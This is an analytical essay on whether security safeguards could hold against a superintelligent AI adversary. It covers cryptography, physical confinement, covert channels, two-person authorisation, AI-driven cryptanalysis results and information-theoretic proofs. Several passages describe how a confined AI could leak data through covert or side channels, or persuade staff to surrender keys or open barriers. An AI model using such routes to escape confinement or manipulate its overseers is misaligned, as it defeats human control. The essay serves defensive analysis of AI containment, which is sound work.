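# Safeguards that could hold against a vastly more capable adversary

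## Three kinds of security and the attacker each assumes

Computer security aims to stop people and programs from reading, changing or using information and machines without permission. Engineers developed it mostly with human attackers in mind, who have human limits on skill, money and patience. An AI system far more capable than any person, often called an artificial superintelligence, would be an attacker without those limits. Some familiar safeguards depend heavily on those limits, though others may hardly depend on them at all.

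Suppose a bank runs such a system on its own premises. A password releases payments, and the system must not learn it. Two officers have to approve any large transfer, and the system must not cause one without their approval. The machine is in a locked room with no network connection (an air gap), and the system must not send anything out. The bank's staff think more slowly and less well than the system. How much that matters depends on whether the system would have to solve a hard problem, obtain information it doesn't have, or get through a physical barrier.

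### What has to be true of the world

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon distinguished how well a cipher resists an enemy with unlimited time and manpower from how much work an enemy must do to break it. In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Diffie and Hellman named the two corresponding kinds of security unconditional and computational. Computational security holds only if the attacker cannot solve a certain mathematical problem in feasible time. Unconditional security, now more often called information-theoretic security, holds even against unlimited computing power, because the attacker lacks the information needed to break the cipher.

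Diffie and Hellman give the example of the cryptogram XMD, made by replacing each letter of an English word with another. It could stand for "now", "and" or "the", and no computation on those three letters can determine which. Longer messages lose this protection. Shannon estimated that 15 letters of such a cipher usually leave many possible readings, about 30 are enough to fix a single one, and at 50 that reading has a probability close to 1. An intercepted text of that length determines the message, which is then protected only by the work needed to recover it. Nearly all encryption in daily use also relies on the work needed to break it, though the amount is far greater.

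Computational security holds only if breaking the system really does require an infeasible amount of computation. Maurer (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Cryptography*, pointed out that nobody had proved any computational problem to be hard in a reasonable model of computation. Every practical system of this kind therefore rests on a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that a given problem has no fast algorithm. It also rests on an assumption users rarely think about, that the key is random and independent of what the attacker already knows.

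Information-theoretic security doesn't assume that any problem is hard to compute, but it still assumes that keys stay secret. It usually also relies on stronger assumptions about the physical world. The one-time pad, which uses a random key as long as the message, works only if the key reached both parties without the attacker seeing it. Maurer also describes a satellite that broadcasts random bits at very low power. Two people who receive close to 50 per cent of the bits wrongly can still agree on a secret key by talking over an open channel that nobody can tamper with, even if an eavesdropper gets only one bit in a thousand wrong. The eavesdropper's reception must be imperfect, so a sufficiently good antenna could defeat the scheme, although no mathematical discovery could.

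Physical security, as used here, works by preventing the attacker from reaching, sensing or altering the thing protected. This requires that the barrier be as strong as its builders believe, that they know of every path through it, and that the people able to open it keep it shut. Even then, a barrier usually only delays an attacker. The US General Services Administration's *Door, Vault, Security* requires vault doors for US national security information to withstand 10 man-minutes of forced entry, which is useful if guards arrive before the attackers get through.

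### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker can do, know and reach. Without one, the claim that something is secure has no definite meaning. Vault standards are a good example because their threat models are explicit. UL (2004), an American standards and testing organisation, grades vault doors by the net working time they withstand: a quarter of an hour for Class M, then half an hour, one hour and two hours for Classes 1 to 3. The standard assumes a burglar with common mechanical tools, electric tools and cutting torches. It excludes explosives and the thermal lance, a burning metal bar that cuts steel, so blowing open a Class 3 door would not show that its rating was wrong.

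Cryptographers grade attackers in a similar way. In Diffie and Hellman's scheme, the weakest attacker has only intercepted ciphertext, a stronger one also has some of the matching original messages, and the strongest can have messages of its choice enciphered and study the results. They advise certifying systems against the stronger attackers, partly because weak designs then fail sooner. The main threat also depends on the channel. On the telephone in 1976 it was impersonation, since the person answering could not tell which phone was calling, while tapping a line was difficult and legally risky. Eavesdropping was the greater danger on radio, where anyone could listen safely but an impostor who transmitted risked discovery.

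In all these cases the opponent knows the general design and lacks only the key. Shannon defended this assumption as "pessimistic and hence safe", and in the long run realistic, because a user must expect the enemy to figure out the system eventually. The assumption is hardly pessimistic when the opponent is an AI system that can read every manual and all the available code.

We have no equivalent of UL's list of tools for a superhuman attacker. UL could exclude the thermal lance because people knew what it was. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, an essay on their report for the research institute RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater instead raise the attacker's assumed abilities in steps, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and ask what the defender can add at each step. This usefully makes the assumptions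 visible, but it cannot show that the list of steps is complete. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, argues that cryptography would not help against an AI system that turned new science into a weapon, as people did with physics and the atomic bomb. This objection doesn't undermine cryptography's guarantees, because its threat models never included such an attack, but it shows that those guarantees may cover little of the danger.

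### Four ways to be more capable

"More capable" is too vague for a threat model. At least four abilities matter, and they affect the three kinds of security to very different degrees.

| The attacker has | Computational security | Information-theoretic security | Physical security |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power | Weaker, but longer keys can compensate | Unaffected | Little direct effect |
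| Better mathematics | May fail completely | Unaffected if the proof is correct | Weaker where faint signals escape |
| Better knowledge of hardware and software | Open to attacks that avoid the mathematics | Open to the same attacks | Open to paths nobody listed |
| Greater power to persuade | Fails if someone gives up the key | Fails if someone gives up the key | Fails if someone opens the door |

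Raw computing power is the easiest of these to plan for. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), counted 26⁴ = 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. That may be enough against a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second could try them all in under half a second. Adding five random letters, however, multiplies the count by almost 12 million, which more than offsets a millionfold increase in the attacker's speed.

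Defenders can't plan for better mathematics the way they can for faster computers. Diffie and Hellman gave 10¹⁰⁰ instructions as an example of an infeasible computation. If every computer became a billion billion times faster, the attacker would still face the equivalent of 10⁸² instructions at the old speed. A new algorithm might need only a few million instructions, and the defender could not have foreseen it from trends in computer hardware. This is why AI cryptanalysis, the use of AI to break ciphers, matters so much to computational security.

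The entry for mathematics under physical security comes from Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A program on a shared computer can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can detect the change in performance. This is a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody intended it for communication. Lampson noted that suitable coding can get a message through reliably however small the effect, as long as it is not zero. The same reasoning applies to a side channel, where information escapes through a system's physical behaviour, such as its timing, power use or radiation. Shielding that reduces the signal to almost nothing slows the leak, perhaps enough to make it harmless, but a better decoder recovers some of the lost speed.

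Knowledge of hardware and software is harder to quantify. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that direct attack on many protection mechanisms is logically impossible, so an attacker has to wait for a hardware failure or search for a mistake in the implementation. They added that nobody can reliably estimate how long that search will take. The problem is worse if the attacker is much better than any human at finding mistakes, because past experience of how long flaws stay hidden is then little help in predicting how long they will stay hidden now.

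The table gives the worst case for persuasion, in which it works. Vermeer and Heitzenrater also treat people as side channels, but argue that an attempt at persuasion may fail and may expose the attacker. The *Hardening* commentary grants that this is the stronger part of their case, but still counts human manipulation as the way past both encryption and shielded rooms. Both agree that a proof about a key offers no protection once someone has been persuaded to give up the key. They disagree about how often persuasion would succeed, which is a question for experiment.

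### Primitive, protocol and practice

Proofs and hardness assumptions usually concern only one part of a safeguard. Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow a division from security engineering into primitives, protocols and practices. Primitives are the basic building blocks, which rest on mathematics or physics. Protocols define how the primitives interact. Practices add the real-world constraints that keep a protocol usable.

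The bank's payment password combines a primitive, a protocol and a set of practices. The primitive is a transformation that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. In the protocol, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to Roger Needham, the computer stores only the transformed password, transforms whatever the user types, and compares the two. Someone who steals the stored list still has to reverse the transformation. The practices are what the staff do with the password, such as picking one that is hard to guess, telling nobody else, and changing it after a set date. For situations where an onlooker might watch the typing, Saltzer and Schroeder mention lists of passwords that each work only once, which the user crosses off one by one.

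Each part can fail while the others stay sound. A mathematician might find a way to reverse the transformation. The protocol proves the user's identity to the computer but does not by itself prove the computer's identity to the user, so the user may type the password into the wrong machine. An officer might also tell the password to a plausible caller, and the payments would go out even though the mathematics was still sound. The vault has the same three parts. Its steel is the primitive, the lock and the rule about who holds the combination are the protocol, and the staff's habits are the practice. ASTM, the standards body, rates a vault as a single unit, at the level of its lowest-rated component.

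Replacing a computational primitive with an information-theoretic one therefore improves a system only if the primitive was the weak component. Saltzer and Schroeder warned half a century ago that concentrating on mechanisms "logically impossible to defeat" may create false confidence in the whole system. But against an attacker with superhuman mathematics, the primitive may well become the weak component, and the system would then need an information-theoretic replacement.

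### Secrecy, confinement and authorisation

The bank wanted to keep a password from the AI system, keep the system inside a room, and stop it from moving money without approval. These three tasks are secrecy, confinement and authorisation, and a tool made for one can be useless for another.

Diffie and Hellman warn that a system that keeps messages private will not in general stop an intruder from replaying old messages or altering them in transit, for example by changing "erase file 7" to "erase file 8". Even the one-time pad, which gives perfect secrecy, gives no assurance of who sent a message unless the message has some redundancy the receiver can check. Authentication needs its own key, and unlike secrecy it cannot be perfect, because a forger always has some chance of guessing correctly. Maurer shows that in any system, a forger who plays optimally succeeds with probability at least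 2^(−H/2), where H is the randomness of the key in bits. Some schemes for short messages reach this bound. With such a scheme and a key of 100 random bits, the forger's chance is 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, and superhuman intelligence does not raise it.

Secrets are also hard to protect because the owner of a copied secret still has it and, unlike the owner of a stolen object, may notice nothing. The vault ratings seem to allow for this. GSA requires the door for classified information to resist 20 man-hours of surreptitious entry, meaning entry that leaves no trace. NAVFAC, the US Navy's facilities engineering command, lists the armoury door with the same ratings against forced and covert entry but none against surreptitious entry. A plausible reason is that somebody will notice a missing rifle. When detection is certain, it can partly replace prevention, because an army that knows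 its plan has leaked can draw up another. Detection is a weaker fallback in computers because, as Saltzer and Schroeder noted, a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase the records of it.

Confinement assumes that the attacker is a program with legitimate access to the data. In Lampson's example, a customer gives confidential data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that the program passes nothing to its owner. Access controls do not help, because the customer has granted the access. The program could leak data by writing to a file or by encoding a few bits in the bill for its services. A leak generally leaves no evidence, whereas a program that does its job badly at least leaves wrong answers. Lampson wrote that total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program, would be sufficient but quite impractical. The alternative is to find and block every channel,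 and he doubted that any rigorous way of finding them all would exist for a system of even moderate complexity. Encryption can make confinement harder, because guards who inspect outgoing messages learn little from messages they cannot read.

The two officers handle authorisation. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend mechanisms that need two keys, as bank safe-deposit boxes do, because once different people hold the keys "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what they protect. The general form is threshold control, which requires at least k out of n parties to agree to an action. Its strength against persuasion depends on how independently the parties judge. If an AI system has a one in ten chance of convincing each officer, and they decide independently, it has a one in a hundred chance of convincing both. If any forged instruction that convinces one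 officer would also convince the other, the chance remains one in ten. Threshold control restricts only the action, so the system may still know every detail of the transfer.

The choice of task also determines where the safeguard must be placed. The *Hardening* commentary distinguishes containing an AI system at its source from stopping it where it tries to do harm. An air gap around the bank's machine contains the system at its source, but it doesn't stop a copy that somebody runs elsewhere. The two-officer rule protects the payments no matter who attacks them, but every other target needs its own rule.

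## How computational security has fared against AI cryptanalysis

Cryptographers trust a hardness assumption mainly because capable people have tried for years to refute it and failed. Many such attempts succeed. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind newer kinds of encryption, notes that in 2022 researchers broke two candidates for US standards, SIKE and Rainbow, the second in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. In April 2024 a researcher named Chen announced a quantum attack on a family of problems, then withdrew it the same month after two people found an error. Cryptographers have some reason to trust an assumption that survives many such attempts, but only people had made these attempts until AI systems began making their own in 2026.

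### HAWK and shortened AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, reports two weaknesses found by a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model had already found coding errors in cryptographic software, but these weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics.

In one result, Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. HAWK is a post-quantum scheme, designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if anyone builds a large enough one. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. Finding and checking the attack took the model about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person supervising the model knew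 theoretical computer science but was not an expert on this kind of scheme, and mostly advised it on matters like keeping track of ideas.

The attack roughly halves the effective key length. For HAWK-256, a small version the designers had offered as a challenge, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million, and the attack now runs in a few hours. It is still impractical against the versions meant for actual use, and doubling the key length would restore the intended security. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and longer keys would have removed much of that advantage. According to a newsletter from Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer confirmed the attack within about five hours of the public announcement, and the HAWK team withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the announcement. A cryptographer's blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results*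 (2026), calls it particularly worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone before, and other schemes may have weaknesses that nobody has had time to look for.

The other result concerned AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, in which both parties hold the same secret key. AES scrambles a message by repeating one operation, called a round, and the version with a 128-bit key has 10 rounds. Cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the cipher's safety margin. They could already attack 7 rounds in theory, and Mythos Preview made the best of these attacks 200 to 800 times faster, which is like shortening a key by 8 to 10 bits. It did not extend the attack to 8 rounds. Even the 7-round attack requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, which would take more than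 a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second.

Mythos Preview also attacked shortened versions of other ciphers, with larger gains:

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages | Same messages, 200 to 800 times faster |
| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2⁹⁸ message pairs and 2⁸⁶ work | Under 2³⁰ messages, under an hour on a desktop computer |
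| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | Over 2⁷⁰ message pairs and 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical recovery of the key |

Attacks on reduced-round versions of LEA and Serpent went from infeasible to practical. But the full ciphers still have many more rounds than these attacks can break, and designers add extra rounds to guard against such improvements.

The first runs against AES found nothing. The model concluded that the cipher was too well studied, and looked for new ideas only after the researcher wrote that models tend not to try because they think the task is impossible. An AI system's failure to find an attack may therefore reflect a lack of persistence more than the strength of the cipher. The model found one method in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in it. This delay hurts defenders more than attackers, because attackers can easily check a practical attack by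 seeing whether it recovers the key.

*some notes about anthropics new results* predicts that symmetric ciphers will hold up better than public-key schemes, which let people communicate securely without first sharing a secret. The designer of a symmetric cipher can make it as messy as speed allows. A public-key scheme needs a mathematical problem with a trapdoor, which lets only the key's owner easily reverse a calculation, and people have found only a handful of suitable problems. The structure that helps the owner may also help an attacker. The July results fit this explanation, since HAWK is a public-key scheme, but they are only a few cases. If every public-key scheme fell and symmetric ciphers survived, people could still communicate in secret by delivering keys in advance, perhaps by courier.

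### The hypotheses that fell in October

Algorithms researchers also make hardness assumptions, some of them much older than HAWK's. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of work had not lowered the exponent. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and its exponent had stayed at 3. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted the hypotheses that these exponents were the best possible, with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. Claude discovered the central algorithm and verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had earlier tried similar approaches without success, simplified and strengthened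 the algorithm.

By 17 November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) had a different algorithm for 3SUM, which *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* sets out in about five pages. It modifies known methods and relies only on simple subtraction tricks. A short refutation could apparently have been found much earlier, so decades of failure to find one were weaker evidence of hardness than they seemed.

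A single algorithm refuted several hypotheses at once. Researchers had proved many results of the form "a fast algorithm for this problem would give a fast algorithm for 3SUM", and took them as evidence that the problem was hard. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) points out that these proofs remain correct but are no longer evidence of hardness. It bases many of the old conclusions on another unproved hypothesis instead. Proofs of the same form had also shown that a fast algorithm for a certain problem about triangles in networks would give fast algorithms for both 3SUM and shortest paths. Claude found a fast algorithm for a version of that problem, and the proofs extended the speed-up to the other two. Assumptions linked in this way should not be expected to fail independently.

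The new algorithm did not help with satisfiability, but the main hypothesis about that problem's difficulty was refuted later the same month. The problem involves n on/off switches and a list of rules, each of which specifies positions for three switches and requires at least one of them to be in its specified position. The task is to decide whether some setting of the switches obeys every rule. There are 2ⁿ settings, about 10³⁰ for 100 switches. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that the time needed must grow like 2^(δn) for some fixed δ above zero, as if a fixed fraction of the switches always had to be tried exhaustively. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes two refutations, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. In both, the exponent in the running time is n divided by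 a quantity that grows without limit, though extremely slowly.

OpenAI checked its result in Lean. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reported that the company asked MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the effort to understand and release it, and that Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before publication.

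No cipher in wide use depends on 3SUM, shortest paths or the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These cases matter because the hypotheses had the same kind of support as the assumptions behind ciphers, and that support turned out not to be enough.

### Asymptotic and concrete security

A result can refute a hypothesis about how fast an attacker's work grows without breaking a cipher at a given key length. Asymptotic security concerns how the work grows as keys get longer without limit, while concrete security concerns how much work is needed at the key length people use. Suppose an attack takes n × 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on an n-bit key. Asymptotically this is a complete break, because the work grows only in proportion to n. But guessing the key takes at most 2ⁿ steps, which is fewer for every key shorter than about 1,010 bits.

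The 3SUM result is similar. For a billion numbers, going from n² to n^1.9992 saves less than 2 per cent of the work, if the constants hidden in both formulas are equal. It would halve the work only at 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers.

The gap is even larger for satisfiability. OpenAI's preprint doesn't state the constant in its exponent, so Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, calculated what various values would imply. With a constant of 2, the general bound beats trying every setting only above about 10³² variables. With 3, the threshold is about 10¹²⁶, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, and with 10 it is about 10³⁵¹⁷. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the preprint's parameters and found that the algorithm behind its main theorem is exhaustive search below 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than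 39,000 digits. Finding a cipher's key can be written as a satisfiability problem, but any such problem that fits in a computer's memory is far too small for the new algorithm to help.

Such thresholds can drop quickly. In a paper dated 30 October and written with Claude models, Majdoddin considered one class of problems and lowered the size at which Anthropic's algorithm would beat the best known methods from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to 2⁴²⁰. But the paper also shows that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can help with the general problem below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so a practical version would need a new idea rather than better tuning.

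HAWK is the opposite case. The attack on it still takes exponential time, so the scheme held up fairly well asymptotically, but its smallest version can be broken in hours. This made the attack more dangerous than the previous one for someone choosing a key length, although it was the weaker theoretical result.

### The attack on structured lattices

The November results came closer to encryption in daily use. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, seem hard even for quantum computers. NIST based two of its post-quantum standards on structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes them more efficient. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA provides signatures. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography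 results* that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, and that the messaging systems Signal and iMessage also use it.

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices, produced with unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown drafts to outside cryptographers, including members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes the group as a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry.

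CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time as roughly n^(poly(k) log n), where n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components, and poly(k) is a polynomial in k. The speed-up appears as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n fixed at 256, and their stronger versions increase k instead.

The formula alone could make the attack look far more dangerous than it is. When n is 256, the n^(log₂ n) part is only 2⁶⁴, but CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations at the smallest standard key sizes, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. The parts that the formula leaves unspecified must therefore raise the exponent from 64 to well over 1,000. By comparison, guessing the 256-bit key that ML-KEM delivers would take at most 2²⁵⁶ tries.

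Those unspecified parts make the attack useless now, but work on them could improve it. CIRG expects the attack to improve in the near future and leaves open whether this will make real systems easier to break. It mentions no barrier like the one Majdoddin found for satisfiability.

There are also new attacks that run on ordinary computers. CIRG mentions some on structured lattices that take slightly less than exponential time. They use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which affected the study of ciphers within weeks even though no cipher depended on the hypothesis. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) proves, under stated conditions, a bound of 2^(O(n/ln ln n)) for the kind of problem that underlies ML-KEM, where n is now the whole dimension. At a dimension of 1,024, the largest in ML-KEM, ln ln n is still below 2, so whether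 the bound matters in practice depends on the hidden constant.

Unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern and are less efficient, held up well in the investigation. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better attack on the mainstream unstructured systems, with quantum or ordinary computers, and its other papers strengthened the theory behind them. CIRG regards this as "meaningful evidence" for their security. The theorems are probably the more durable part of that evidence, since a more capable attacker cannot undo a correct proof, although such proofs usually show only that one problem is at least as hard as another. The failed search's strength as evidence depends on how hard the models searched, as the early AES runs show. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each.

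### Would infinite intelligence have to guess the key?

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Governable AI*, their case for controlling AI systems by cryptographic means, that even an infinitely intelligent AI system could break a cryptographic system only by exhaustive key search, trying one key after another. They calculate that if each of the world's 8 billion people contributed a 128-core processor, finding a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years on average.

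Physics supports the claim that exhaustive search for such a key is hopeless. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A search that erased only one bit for each key would erase 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.16 × 10⁷⁷ bits and need

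1.16 × 10⁷⁷ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules.

The Sun emits about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules in a year. The search would use the Sun's entire output for nearly 3 × 10²² years, about two trillion times the age of the universe.

The bound gives much weaker protection to shorter keys. For a 128-bit key, the same calculation gives about 10¹⁸ joules, roughly one per cent of the electricity the world generates in a year. Real computers use vastly more energy per step than this minimum, but a superhuman system might narrow that gap through better engineering. The bound would not apply to a computer that never erased anything. Grover's algorithm would let a quantum computer search 2²⁵⁶ keys in about 2¹²⁸ steps.

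A more serious problem is that the bound sets the resources needed for each guess but doesn't show that the attacker has to guess. The letter-substitution cipher that Shannon studied has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, and trying them all at a billion a second would take almost 13 billion years. Yet people solve such puzzles with a pencil, because common letters and short words let them rule out enormous numbers of keys at once. The attack on HAWK-256 likewise needed only one in 67 million of the expected steps, without reducing the work in any single step.

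Wang and colleagues add the condition that the underlying hardness assumptions remain valid. But that condition already rules out good shortcuts, so the argument assumes what it was meant to establish. One of their examples is factoring large numbers, the problem behind the older public-key scheme RSA. Methods of factoring far faster than exhaustive search have existed for decades, which is why RSA keys have 2,048 bits or more while AES keys have at most 256.

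If an attacker can use a cipher only as a sealed box, putting in keys and seeing which one works, then provably no amount of intelligence avoids a long search. But real ciphers have published designs, and a more intelligent attacker would be better at studying them. Extending the proof to AES or a lattice scheme would require a proof of hardness, which, as Maurer pointed out, practical systems lack.

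### From fallen hypotheses to ciphers in use

AI systems have refuted assumptions that experts had relied on for decades, so human failure to find a fast algorithm is now weaker evidence that none exists. The chance that any particular cipher in use will be broken is much harder to estimate, because we know about the successes in detail but little about the targets that resisted, and so have no success rate to extrapolate from. Anthropic wrote in July that only a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. Full AES has no known practical attack after that year of rapid progress, which is reassuring about those models but is weaker evidence that AES would withstand a far more capable system.

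The public record may also be incomplete. On 2 December three US government agencies announced that AI companies had told them of new findings that affect some of the cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, says the lattice papers contributed to the warning, while TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) treats the discoveries as still secret. Both could be right if the agencies know of more than the lattice papers. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

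CIRG also recommends continuing the move to post-quantum standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the lattice attack needs. Ryan advises those who already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, since a hurried change could introduce mistakes. The two recommendations are compatible because CIRG's is mainly for people who have yet to move.

The group also advises planning in case any single assumption fails. It encourages hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break them all. It also encourages systems whose operators can replace a scheme quickly, and wants standards bodies to approve more varied designs, including less efficient ones. NIST has already picked one backup, HQC, which Otto notes is built on different mathematics.

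A hybrid is valuable to the extent that its parts fail independently, like the bank's two officers. Basing the parts on different mathematics should help, but the October results showed that problems which look quite different can share a weakness. An attacker with far better mathematics might be a common cause of failure, breaking several schemes at once, even ones that no human has managed to connect.

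Quickly replacing a cryptographic scheme works better for signatures than for encryption. People can stop accepting a signature scheme once it becomes doubtful, but replacing a cipher does not protect messages that somebody has already recorded. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports the US National Security Agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock once AI breakthroughs mature. A message sent today that must stay secret for fifty years needs a cipher that will withstand fifty years of mathematical progress, much of it probably made by machines.

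## Proofs of secrecy that hold against unlimited computing power

Some ciphers will survive fifty years of mathematical progress, whoever makes it, because mathematics alone cannot break them. Since 1949, cryptographers have proved that certain ways of hiding, authenticating and sharing information are secure against an attacker who can carry out any computation instantly. Most of the proofs are short and need only arithmetic with remainders. They typically show that what the attacker sees fits every possible secret equally well, so further computation doesn't help. These methods require a large supply of secret random numbers and depend on assumptions about what and whom the attacker can reach.

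### The one-time pad and the length of its key

Suppose the message is 1011 and both parties already hold the random key 0110. The sender adds the two bit by bit, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, and transmits the result, 1101. The receiver adds the key again and gets back 1011. An eavesdropper can quickly try all 16 keys on 1101, but this doesn't help, because each of the 16 possible messages comes out exactly once. For example, the key 1101 gives 0000, and the key 0010 gives 1111.

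The eavesdropper may have had a good idea of the message beforehand. Shannon therefore defined perfect secrecy by a comparison. Once the enemy has intercepted the ciphertext E, the probability of every message M must be the same as it was before. By Bayes' theorem,

P(M given E) = P(M) × P(E given M) / P(E).

For the four-bit pad, P(E given M) is 1/16 for every message, because exactly one of the 16 equally likely keys turns M into E. P(E) is the average of P(E given M) over all the messages, so it is also 1/16. The two cancel in Bayes' rule, so an eavesdropper who was 90 per cent sure of the message before seeing the ciphertext is still 90 per cent sure afterwards. The pad doesn't stop a very capable attacker from predicting messages well from other evidence, but it ensures that the ciphertext doesn't improve those predictions.

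Shannon foresaw the objection that the enemy still learns that somebody sent a message, and suggested encrypting a blank whenever there is nothing to say. The ciphertext also reveals the message's length, which the parties can hide by padding every message to a fixed size. The theory grew out of Shannon's classified 1945 report, which, as Diffie (2015) points out, came before the general theory of information that the published paper seems to apply.

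The pad's drawback is the size of its key, and Shannon proved that no cipher with perfect secrecy can avoid it. Every message must be able to produce every ciphertext the eavesdropper might intercept, or the eavesdropper could rule some messages out. But one key cannot turn two messages into the same ciphertext, or the receiver would not know which one was sent. There must therefore be at least as many keys as messages. With a three-bit key, the eavesdropper could decrypt 1101 in only eight ways and would rule out at least half of the 16 messages.

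The general form of the bound uses entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. For possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits.

A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and a random four-bit key has four. Anyone who holds the ciphertext and learns the key K can read the message, so the enemy cannot be more uncertain about the message than about the key:

H(M given E) ≤ H(K given E) ≤ H(K).

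Under perfect secrecy the enemy's uncertainty about the message stays at H(M) after the interception, so H(K) must be at least H(M).

Predictable messages need less key because the bound depends on uncertainty about the message rather than its length. If the only possible messages are "yes" and "no", one random bit is enough. Shannon proposed removing a message's redundancy and encrypting what is left. He estimated that English is about half redundant, so this would roughly halve the key needed on average for English messages.

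Stretching a short key with a formula does not avoid the bound. *The Unbreakable Cipher*, a declassified American paper, considers using the digits of π as a key. The digits never end, but only a limited number of irrational numbers can be described as briefly as "π", and the enemy can try them one by one. Such a system can be secure only for a finite amount of traffic. The bound also explains why using a pad twice is insecure, since two four-bit messages form 256 possible pairs but a single four-bit key has only 16 values.

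Shannon thought perfect secrecy was suitable for correspondence between the highest levels of command, or where there are few possible messages. Larger uses required too much key. Storage is now cheap, and a one-terabyte drive holds enough key for 100 million messages of 10,000 characters. But someone still has to fill the drive with truly random bits and get it to the right person without anyone copying it on the way.

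### A tag that a forger can only guess

The one-time pad hides a message but doesn't stop an attacker from altering it. If an attacker flips the last bit of the ciphertext 1101, the last bit of the decrypted message flips too, whatever it was.

Carter and Wegman (1981), in *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality*, gave a provably secure way to detect such changes. The two parties share a secret hash function, a rule that reduces a message to a short number. The sender attaches this number as a tag, and the receiver recomputes it. One simple version uses a prime number p and two secret random numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1. The tag for a message m is

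t = am + b mod p,

where "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p.

With p = 11, a = 4 and b = 7, the message 3 gets the tag 4 × 3 + 7 = 19, which is 8 modulo 11. For each value of a, exactly one value of b gives the message 3 the tag 8, so all 11 values of a remain equally likely to an attacker who sees this message and tag. To replace the message with 5, the attacker needs the tag 5a + b, which equals 8 + 2a modulo 11. This takes each of the 11 possible values exactly once as a runs from 0 to 10, so any tag the attacker picks is right with probability 1/11.

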